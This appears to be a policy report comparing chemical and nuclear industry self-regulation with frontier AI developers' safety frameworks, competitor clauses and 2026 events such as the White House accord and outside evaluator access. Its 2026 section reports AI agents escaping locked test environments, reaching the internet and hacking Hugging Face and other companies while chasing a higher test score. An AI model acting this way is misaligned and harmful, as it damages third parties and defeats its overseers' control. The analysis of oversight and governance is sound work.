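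It is hard to know how much of this improvement to credit to INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries nearly all firms adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. They chose the chemical industry partly because it had enough non-members. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution. Any evaluation of an agreement among all five frontier developers would also lack a comparison group.

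Ellis's figures also show that nuclear safety was profitable. A reactor that runs at 91 percent of its maximum output instead of 63 sells 44 percent more electricity, which it can't do if faults keep shutting it down. AI developers have some similar incentives, because customers dislike unreliable models. However, testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon brings in no revenue if the model passes and delays the release if it fails.

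### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The two programmes differed in how members were monitored, what happened to those that did not comply, how much members depended on each other's reputations and whether the law backed the rules. The table compares both programmes with frontier AI.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Self-assessment | Regular inspection by experienced operators | Outside tests of some models, mostly on terms the developers accept |
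| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory, never used | Grades, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | None from the industry itself |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Partial |
| Legal backing | Pollution laws, but none for the codes | A regulator that can close plants | Some state laws, but no federal licensing of models |

With only two cases, we can't measure how much each condition contributes, but the chemical industry helps rule out some explanations. Its companies had a shared reputation to protect from the beginning, but this didn't make members cut pollution faster. The later audits improved monitoring without a clear effect on emissions. Sanctions and legal backing are therefore the most likely explanation for INPO's better record, and frontier AI is weakest in these two areas. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the management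 scholar Andrew King similarly lists outside coercion as a feature of effective programmes, along with impartial evaluation and a forum for changing the rules.

The comparison leaves out competition, which may matter as much as any of the four conditions. King and Lenox note that regulation limited economic competition among nuclear utilities, so a utility in Ohio could lend its best engineer to a plant in Georgia without losing customers. If Google DeepMind's staff inspected OpenAI's unreleased models, they would see a competitor's trade secrets worth billions. An inspection body for AI would therefore probably need its own permanent staff, as the US financial industry's self-regulator has.

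Frontier AI has very few firms, whereas INPO had 27 members when the NRC described it and the chemical association had about 180. Five companies can keep track of one another more easily, and each has a larger stake in the industry's reputation. Newcomers could still undermine an agreement among them. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO, although its members include every utility that now runs a plant. A new AI company could similarly decide that an agreement among the leading developers mainly protects those developers.

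The developers' shared reputation also has limits as an incentive for safety. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, as a second meltdown would have done for the nuclear utilities. But an AI company can also profit from a rival's smaller failures, because customers can switch to its model the same day, whereas households in Pennsylvania could not switch to a safer reactor. Companies can also protect their reputation without removing the danger. King and Lenox contrast the chemical association with a fishermen's union, whose members go hungry if they overfish, whatever the public thinks of them. A chemical company suffers from its own pollution mainly when other people notice, so its trade association can help it by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

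Sanctions can also come from private companies. The nearest equivalent to the nuclear insurers may be the companies that rent computing power to AI developers, because a developer that lost access to chips could not train its next model. A cloud provider could make regular inspection a condition of the contract. But Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Google trains frontier models itself, so they would be punishing a company they partly own or, in Google's case, a direct competitor. Insurers would not have this conflict, but they would need a way to estimate the cost of accidents that have never happened.

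Legal backing can also weaken if the regulator begins to rely on the industry's own body. GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, it had also decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

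## How safety frameworks spread from one developer to the next

All five frontier developers now have a safety framework, and none had one before September 2023. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 it proposed that developers publish "responsible scaling policies", which would tie particular safeguards to particular levels of capability. Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

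| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | METR proposes responsible scaling policies |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's second version makes it easier to loosen safeguards if rivals lag |
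| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's second version adds a competitor clause |
| July to September 2025 | Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks |
| 1 January 2026 | A Californian law requiring frameworks takes effect |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's third version drops its promise to pause |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework for legal purposes |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will rewrite its Preparedness Framework |

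The total has barely changed since. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, still counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026. Four more companies joined the Seoul promise after the summit, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them as having kept the promise and six as having published nothing, while IBM and Samsung have published documents of a different kind. Two of the six, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had none either.

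### What the frameworks have in common

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. Six companies' frameworks had all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi-based G42. xAI (now SpaceXAI) was the only frontier developer whose framework lacked one or more.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 | Frontier developers without it |
|---|---|---|
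| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | None |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | None |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | None |
| A timetable for tests | 9 | xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | xAI |

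The elements that every company adopted are mostly the least binding ones. A company gives up nothing by planning to update its policy, but it could lose its place in the market by committing to halt development under certain conditions. However, METR both wrote the original proposal and chose the nine elements, so the comparison was likely to show similarities.

The wording of the thresholds is better evidence that developers borrowed from one another. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerned help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a first degree in science. OpenAI's concerned novices with "a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's mentioned people with a scientific or technical education. Google DeepMind's instead concerned the extra harm that attackers with modest resources could do. The frameworks also cover similar dangers. Eleven of the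 twelve include biological or chemical weapons, and the exception, from the Canadian company Cohere, concentrates on problems such as malware and illegal discrimination. But only six cover AI that automates AI research, so the companies didn't simply copy a complete list.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic aimed to make its safety policy "exportable" and hoped that other companies would draw on it when they wrote their own (Anthropic, 2026). When it announced the third version of the policy, it described this process as a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them (Anthropic, 2026). Similar policies might then become a voluntary standard for the industry or shape new laws.

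Anthropic also intended the policy to make its growing staff treat safeguards as urgent, by requiring them before a model could launch. If a model crossed a threshold, for instance by becoming able to help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected some later safeguards to be more than any single company could put in place alone, and hoped that governments would be willing to help by then.

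Anthropic's verdict in February 2026 was mixed. The policy had worked inside the company, where it led staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic put its stricter set of safeguards into effect in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and with influencing laws in California, New York and the European Union. (In fact OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after it.)

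The attempt to build agreement about the danger mostly failed. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments moved slowly. Some of the safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

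Safety frameworks spread among developers without a shared view of when to act on them. Meyer and Rowan's theory of respected practices would roughly predict this, since a developer can gain legitimacy by publishing thresholds without accepting anyone else's judgment that a model has crossed one. More encouragingly, Anthropic reports that some other companies have introduced filters similar to its own, a step that required engineering and not only a new document.

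### Evaluators, summits and laws

OpenAI could plausibly have studied Anthropic's policy and written its own in three months. But METR had proposed the idea to the industry, so the two companies could have followed METR independently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, acknowledges that its approach draws on METR's proposal and on the industry's best practices. However, the acknowledgement does not name Anthropic, and OpenAI wrote it more than two years after its first framework.

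METR still connects the companies by publishing example frameworks and offering to help any developer that is considering one. People also carry ideas between organisations. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and promote the proposal in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and then led the rewriting of its policy. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure. These connections make Anthropic's example less important than the timeline suggests, though developers are presumably easier to persuade once a leading company has adopted the proposal.

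Government summits explain the later frameworks better than the early ones. Nine of the twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, and all nine had signed the promise to publish a framework, either in Seoul or later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025, the month of the follow-up summit in Paris, which was the deadline signatories had agreed to. That timing suggests outside pressure, but the pressure can't have been very strong, because eight of the twenty signatories still haven't published a framework of the promised kind. Companies that already intended to write a framework were probably also more willing to sign. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit opened, and could have been responding to its rivals, the coming summit or both.

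No law required the first twelve companies to publish frameworks when they did, but laws now help to keep those frameworks in place. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the Californian law imposed new duties on frontier developers from 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework, describe its capability thresholds and comply with what it has written. If Anthropic abandoned its policy, OpenAI would still need a framework to operate legally in California. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of these duties apply only to the largest companies' most computationally demanding models, so the law mainly binds the small group that had already adopted the practice.

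The law's influence shows most clearly in how OpenAI has treated manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and dealt with it through other policies. Three months later the European Union published a code of practice that lists four dangers for developers to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 document to satisfy the European code and the Californian law, and the document covers exactly those four dangers. OpenAI's approach to manipulation was still exploratory, and the company doubted that testing before release was the best way to deal with the problem. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have put manipulation back into a framework without the code. Google DeepMind's revised framework of September 2025 also covers manipulation.

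But much of the content of these laws came from the companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state AI bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. METR's idea therefore passed from a few companies into legislation, which then required those companies to keep following it. This makes the early adopters more influential than a count of their imitators would suggest. If they weaken their practices, legislators may also have less to build on.

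The laws have also led Anthropic and OpenAI to each put their legal duties in one document and their voluntary policy in another. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go further than the law requires. A company that must follow whatever it publishes has a reason to keep its ambitious promises in a separate document, which it can revise with less legal risk.

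### Clauses about competitors

A competitor clause allows or requires a company to change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. METR's 2023 proposal already included one. If a cautious developer stopped alone, a careless one might take the lead. METR therefore suggested that developers could keep the option of continuing if their rivals' progress was creating an unacceptable risk and they had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. A developer using this option would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

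Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version set a much lower bar. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer, not just a bad actor, passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic promised to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

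Six months later, OpenAI added its own clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

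These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because a rival must have released a dangerous system, not just be close to building one. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk may also be weaker than it looks, because it is easiest to meet when the rival's release is most harmful. An attacker needs only one helpful model, so once a rival has released one, a second adds fairly little to the danger.

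### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections whatever other developers did. Most of the stronger measures, including security against hackers working for powerful states, became recommendations for the whole industry.

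The July update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

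The new policy contains three commitments about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
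- If a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost than the competitor did, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay anything in this case.

The first two commitments apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The third has no such limit, so it is the most relevant to rivals' current safeguards.

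Anthropic also took on new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must also publish a list of safety goals and will grade itself against them. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report.

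Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy was also conditional, because of its competitor clause, and that the main change was to the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

### When clauses lower standards and when they raise them

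Suppose developers A, B and C each test new models for eight weeks. Each has a policy clause that lets it shorten its tests to match its least careful rival, and each returns to eight weeks when the clause no longer allows shorter tests. Then C runs short of money and breaks its own policy by releasing a model after three weeks. A and B cut their tests to three weeks as well. A year later C finds new investors and returns to eight weeks, but the clause lets A and B stay at three because each is matching the other.

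OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective would prevent this. Suppose that A and B must each test for at least a week longer than whichever rival tests for the shortest time. If C cuts its tests to three weeks, A and B can cut theirs to four, but no lower. When C returns to eight, A can no longer justify four weeks by pointing to B's four, so it has to test for five. B then has to test for six weeks, A for seven and B for eight, after which A can't use B's tests to justify staying at seven.

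| Event | Weeks of testing if A and B may match the least careful rival | Weeks if they must stay a week ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A 8, B 8, C 8 | A 8, B 8, C 8 |
| C cuts its tests | A 3, B 3, C 3 | A 4, B 4, C 3 |
| C restores its tests | A 3, B 3, C 8 | A 8, B 8, C 8 |

The recovery depends on the companies being able to compare their safeguards. Weeks are easy to count, but A may have better testing software and B better biologists. Each could then sincerely believe its own safeguards are more protective, and both could stay at four weeks.

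Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards can raise standards. Suppose C spends $50 million on a filter that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, while A's and B's filters block 90 percent. B could build the same filter for $55 million, so a clause like Anthropic's would require it to try. The clause wouldn't apply to A, which has fewer engineers and would have to spend $200 million, so A could keep its old filter. If B and C also have clauses that let them match their least careful rival, both could then drop to 90 percent.

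This kind of clause works less well for testing time. A company has to delay its release to match a rival that tests for eight weeks, and Anthropic hasn't promised to delay a release just because one competitor has a better safeguard.

Anthropic's commitment for the case where all competitors have strong safety practices recreates the strict-or-loose game, in which developers can settle on either all being strict or all being loose. If every developer made the same commitment from Anthropic's new, lower starting point, the condition would be met only if some of them became strict voluntarily. The evidence must also cover every relevant competitor, so each additional rival makes the strict outcome harder to reach.

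### The defence of version 3 and the fear of imitation

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year before Anthropic made it, and he defended it as more than a reluctant concession to competition. He thought no realistic plan would have met the old policy's later requirements in time without a pause that might have lasted years. He also thought the policy gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. If its staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work, so they were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

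Karnofsky also argued that a unilateral pause by Anthropic would accomplish little. Without convincing evidence of danger, Anthropic would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because some companies close behind the leaders would see its pause as an opportunity, not a warning. In terms of the strict-or-loose game, he put the chance that such rivals would respond with restraint near zero, and with odds that low a company should choose to be loose.

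This judgment of those rivals may be accurate, but it could also affect other developers. A developer that was undecided about restraint now knows that the company most identified with safety doesn't count on others to show it. Karnofsky answered the objection that Anthropic was signalling a race to the bottom by saying that it had only removed a commitment to pause and could still choose to do so. Anthropic stated this explicitly in an April update to the policy.

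Karnofsky hoped that other companies would make similar changes. He expected competition over visible work to matter more than competition over policy wording. If Anthropic published good risk reports, outsiders could compare them with its rivals' reports and press the rivals to improve.

Williams and Freund feared that rivals would copy only part of the change. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and its statement that the old commitments were unrealistic might give them an excuse to drop theirs without publishing risk reports or safety goals instead. This fear is reasonable, because dropping a promise to pause gives a company more freedom, while a risk report takes staff time and may embarrass it. Williams and Freund still came to view version 3 more favourably after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy, and thought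 it better to be honest about that. They also praised the promise to match rivals' safeguards and encouraged other companies to copy it.

### What the other developers did next

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some cited their competitors. This looks like the imitation that Williams and Freund feared, though the dates only partly fit. OpenAI's competitor clause is ten months older than version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so if OpenAI copied Anthropic, it copied Anthropic's clause of October 2024. Google DeepMind and Meta may have imitated version 3, but they could equally have reached the same view of the competition by themselves.

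The companies also expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. When METR compared frameworks in December 2025, Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Six months later it also covered losing control of a model, a danger named in the European code. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the risks of using models internally. At least the first two were already in the September 2025 version, so it is unclear how much Google DeepMind changed after February. xAI also replaced its August 2025 framework, which Future of Life Institute (2025) used as its baseline, with a fuller one, but the institute found no procedure linking crossed thresholds to release decisions.

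The frameworks became longer while some of their most demanding promises became weaker. Outside pressure explains the added length fairly well, since the laws require companies to describe how they handle certain dangers. But the laws don't require a company to promise to stop if its rivals continue.

OpenAI then moved towards stricter rules. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: one of the company's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI told reporters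 that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the break-in.

The existing framework mainly covered what a company must do before releasing a model. At the lower of its two capability levels, it required security controls during development but full safeguards only before release. At the higher level, it required full safeguards during development too. OpenAI now wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and had begun to monitor more of its internal work, which took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It cited its own model's conduct and its own test results as reasons, not a rival's policy. A shock and an if-then commitment explain this change better than imitation does.

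The old framework remained in use while OpenAI worked on its replacement. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the highest level. This also gave OpenAI a legal reason to revise its documents. Under the European code, developers should define at least one level of each danger that their model hasn't reached, and the top level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's legal framework closely resembles the one Astra had met.

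Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a structured argument for safety before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. It took the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had drawn on the same methods when it revised its policy in October 2024, and in version 3 of that policy it asks developers for a "strong argument" that risk is contained. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's example, or both companies may have hired people who already knew how to make safety cases in other industries.

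## The moves of 2026: who acted first, who followed and why

OpenAI took three months to follow Anthropic's first safety framework with its own, and Google DeepMind took eight. Companies often responded to one another faster in 2026, in one case on the same day. The table lists the year's main moves towards caution in order of the date the first company announced each one.

| Date | Move | First | Later |
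|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Restricting access to a model with strong hacking ability | Anthropic | OpenAI, a week later, for a specialised model |
| 21 July | Disclosing that models had reached outside systems during tests | OpenAI | Anthropic, within about a month; Meta, by late September |
| 7 August | Holding back work on its own next model | OpenAI | Anthropic, which disclosed a delay on 26 October |
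| 12 September | Promising outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic | OpenAI, the same day |
| 29 September | Signing the White House accord | No single company | Six companies together |

### Anthropic's restricted model

On 7 April, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards.

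On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, and offered it only to vetted users. OpenAI had started its access programme for such users in February, and it probably couldn't have prepared a new version of a model in a week. It also kept the ordinary GPT-5.4 on general sale. Both companies' models were getting better at hacking, and each company could see this in its own tests. A common shock is therefore the best explanation for the two restrictions, though Anthropic's announcement may have hastened OpenAI's.

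The other developers' actions are harder to interpret, because a company can only withhold a model that it has. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog sceptical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he was right about the lead, Google, Meta and xAI had no comparable model to restrict in April, and their inaction would not be evidence that they were unwilling to restrict one.

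The lead also made restraint easier, because a company that is several months ahead can wait for a while without losing its place. Anthropic's announcement also alarmed the Trump administration, which Axios describes as taking on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Some of the outside pressure on developers later in the year therefore began with Anthropic's own decision.

### Disclosures and pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

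On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking skills. Anthropic later reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

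The incidents probably had a common cause. The developers were running similar tests on models of similar ability, so the same weakness in the tests' design could lead to break-ins at several companies that had no contact with each other. The disclosures had different causes. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose, since the companies its agents had attacked could have gone public themselves. Its account then gave other developers a reason to search their own records and made whatever they found less embarrassing to admit.

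Suppose a company would lose 10 units of reputation if it alone disclosed a damaging secret, and 12 if the secret leaked. If the chance of a leak is one half, the company would lose 6 on average by staying silent, so it keeps the secret. Once two rivals have disclosed theirs, it might lose only 3 by disclosing, so it does better to disclose. Such disclosures are strategic complements, meaning each makes the others more attractive, and one forced disclosure can lead to several voluntary ones.

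Infosecurity Magazine's list of companies that had made such disclosures by the end of September did not include Google or xAI. They may have had no incidents, not looked for any, or found some and not disclosed them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, which makes it less likely that Google and xAI had none, but he did not name the companies involved.

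OpenAI also paused jobs in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and introduced stricter controls. On 7 August it paused internal activity on Astra, the model it thought might have reached its highest level of cyber capability. Eleven days later, the Astra work and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

No rival had paused first, so OpenAI wasn't imitating anyone. A common shock explains the timing but not why OpenAI acted alone. Every developer read the same news in July, and Amodei argued that each of them should behave as if the incident had happened to it. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after he published that argument, though he had said clearly that he wasn't calling for a halt to training or technical progress. A company seems to respond more strongly when its own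 model causes the damage.

Even OpenAI may have learned little from the break-in that its staff didn't already know. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier. If that is right, the incident mattered more because management could no longer ignore it than because it provided new evidence.

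### The promise of employee-like access

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

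His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

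Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), dates Altman's pledge to 12 September as well. Other leaders supported Amodei without pledging to do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the general idea but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

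OpenAI had been moving in this direction for weeks, which suggests that its same-day response was not pure imitation. Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism on 4 June, the first frontier developer to do so. Both companies then endorsed the employees' petition on slowing development, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. In his reply to Amodei, he said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

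After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI was therefore ahead of Anthropic's September pledge in letting outsiders investigate at all.

Both companies were thinking about outside scrutiny because of the common shock, but Altman promised this particular kind of access that day because he was imitating the other company. OpenAI could copy only the promise that quickly, because it can't have worked out in a few hours which source code, training data and staff the evaluators would see.

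Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way good practices spread to rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

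This is plausible, but it comes from the person with the most to gain from the story. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise the practice to show that they would fit in, which would give its rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care. The rivals would then be following statements that contain little private evidence, as in an information cascade. Hiring also works too slowly to explain a same-day reply, unless Altman was anticipating what recruits would think.

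### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All five frontier developers therefore took part. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to have:

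- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that ensure models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well;
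- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both and oversees the repairs.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording. The companies also promised to meet to set safety standards, and committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law required them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it.

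Many other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon have both published safety frameworks, so a general refusal to make safety promises can't explain why they did not sign.

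The signed joint text suggests that the companies acted by agreement. Outside pressure also played a part, since the White House brought them together, but it did not push for a slowdown. Trump had already rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. None of the four commitments requires a company to delay a model or limits how fast capabilities may grow.

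The companies probably weren't trying to head off a federal law either. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model predicts voluntary action when the threat of a law is credible, and this threat was weak. Trump opposed legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus in Congress was elusive. State laws, lawsuits and public opinion were more pressing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in each company's technology.

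The accord set a lower standard than the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made on 12 September. It replaced employee-like access with an assessment by "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a requirement a company could meet with a few visits a year. It still raised the standard for Google, Meta and xAI, which hadn't made the September promise. Terms that all five developers would sign could hardly be stricter than the least willing of them would accept. The accord also gave Anthropic and OpenAI a weaker promise to cite later.

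### Whether the evaluators have started work

Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Faculty, under more limited, early-stage arrangements.

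After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this finding, though Anthropic might have preferred to keep it quiet. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

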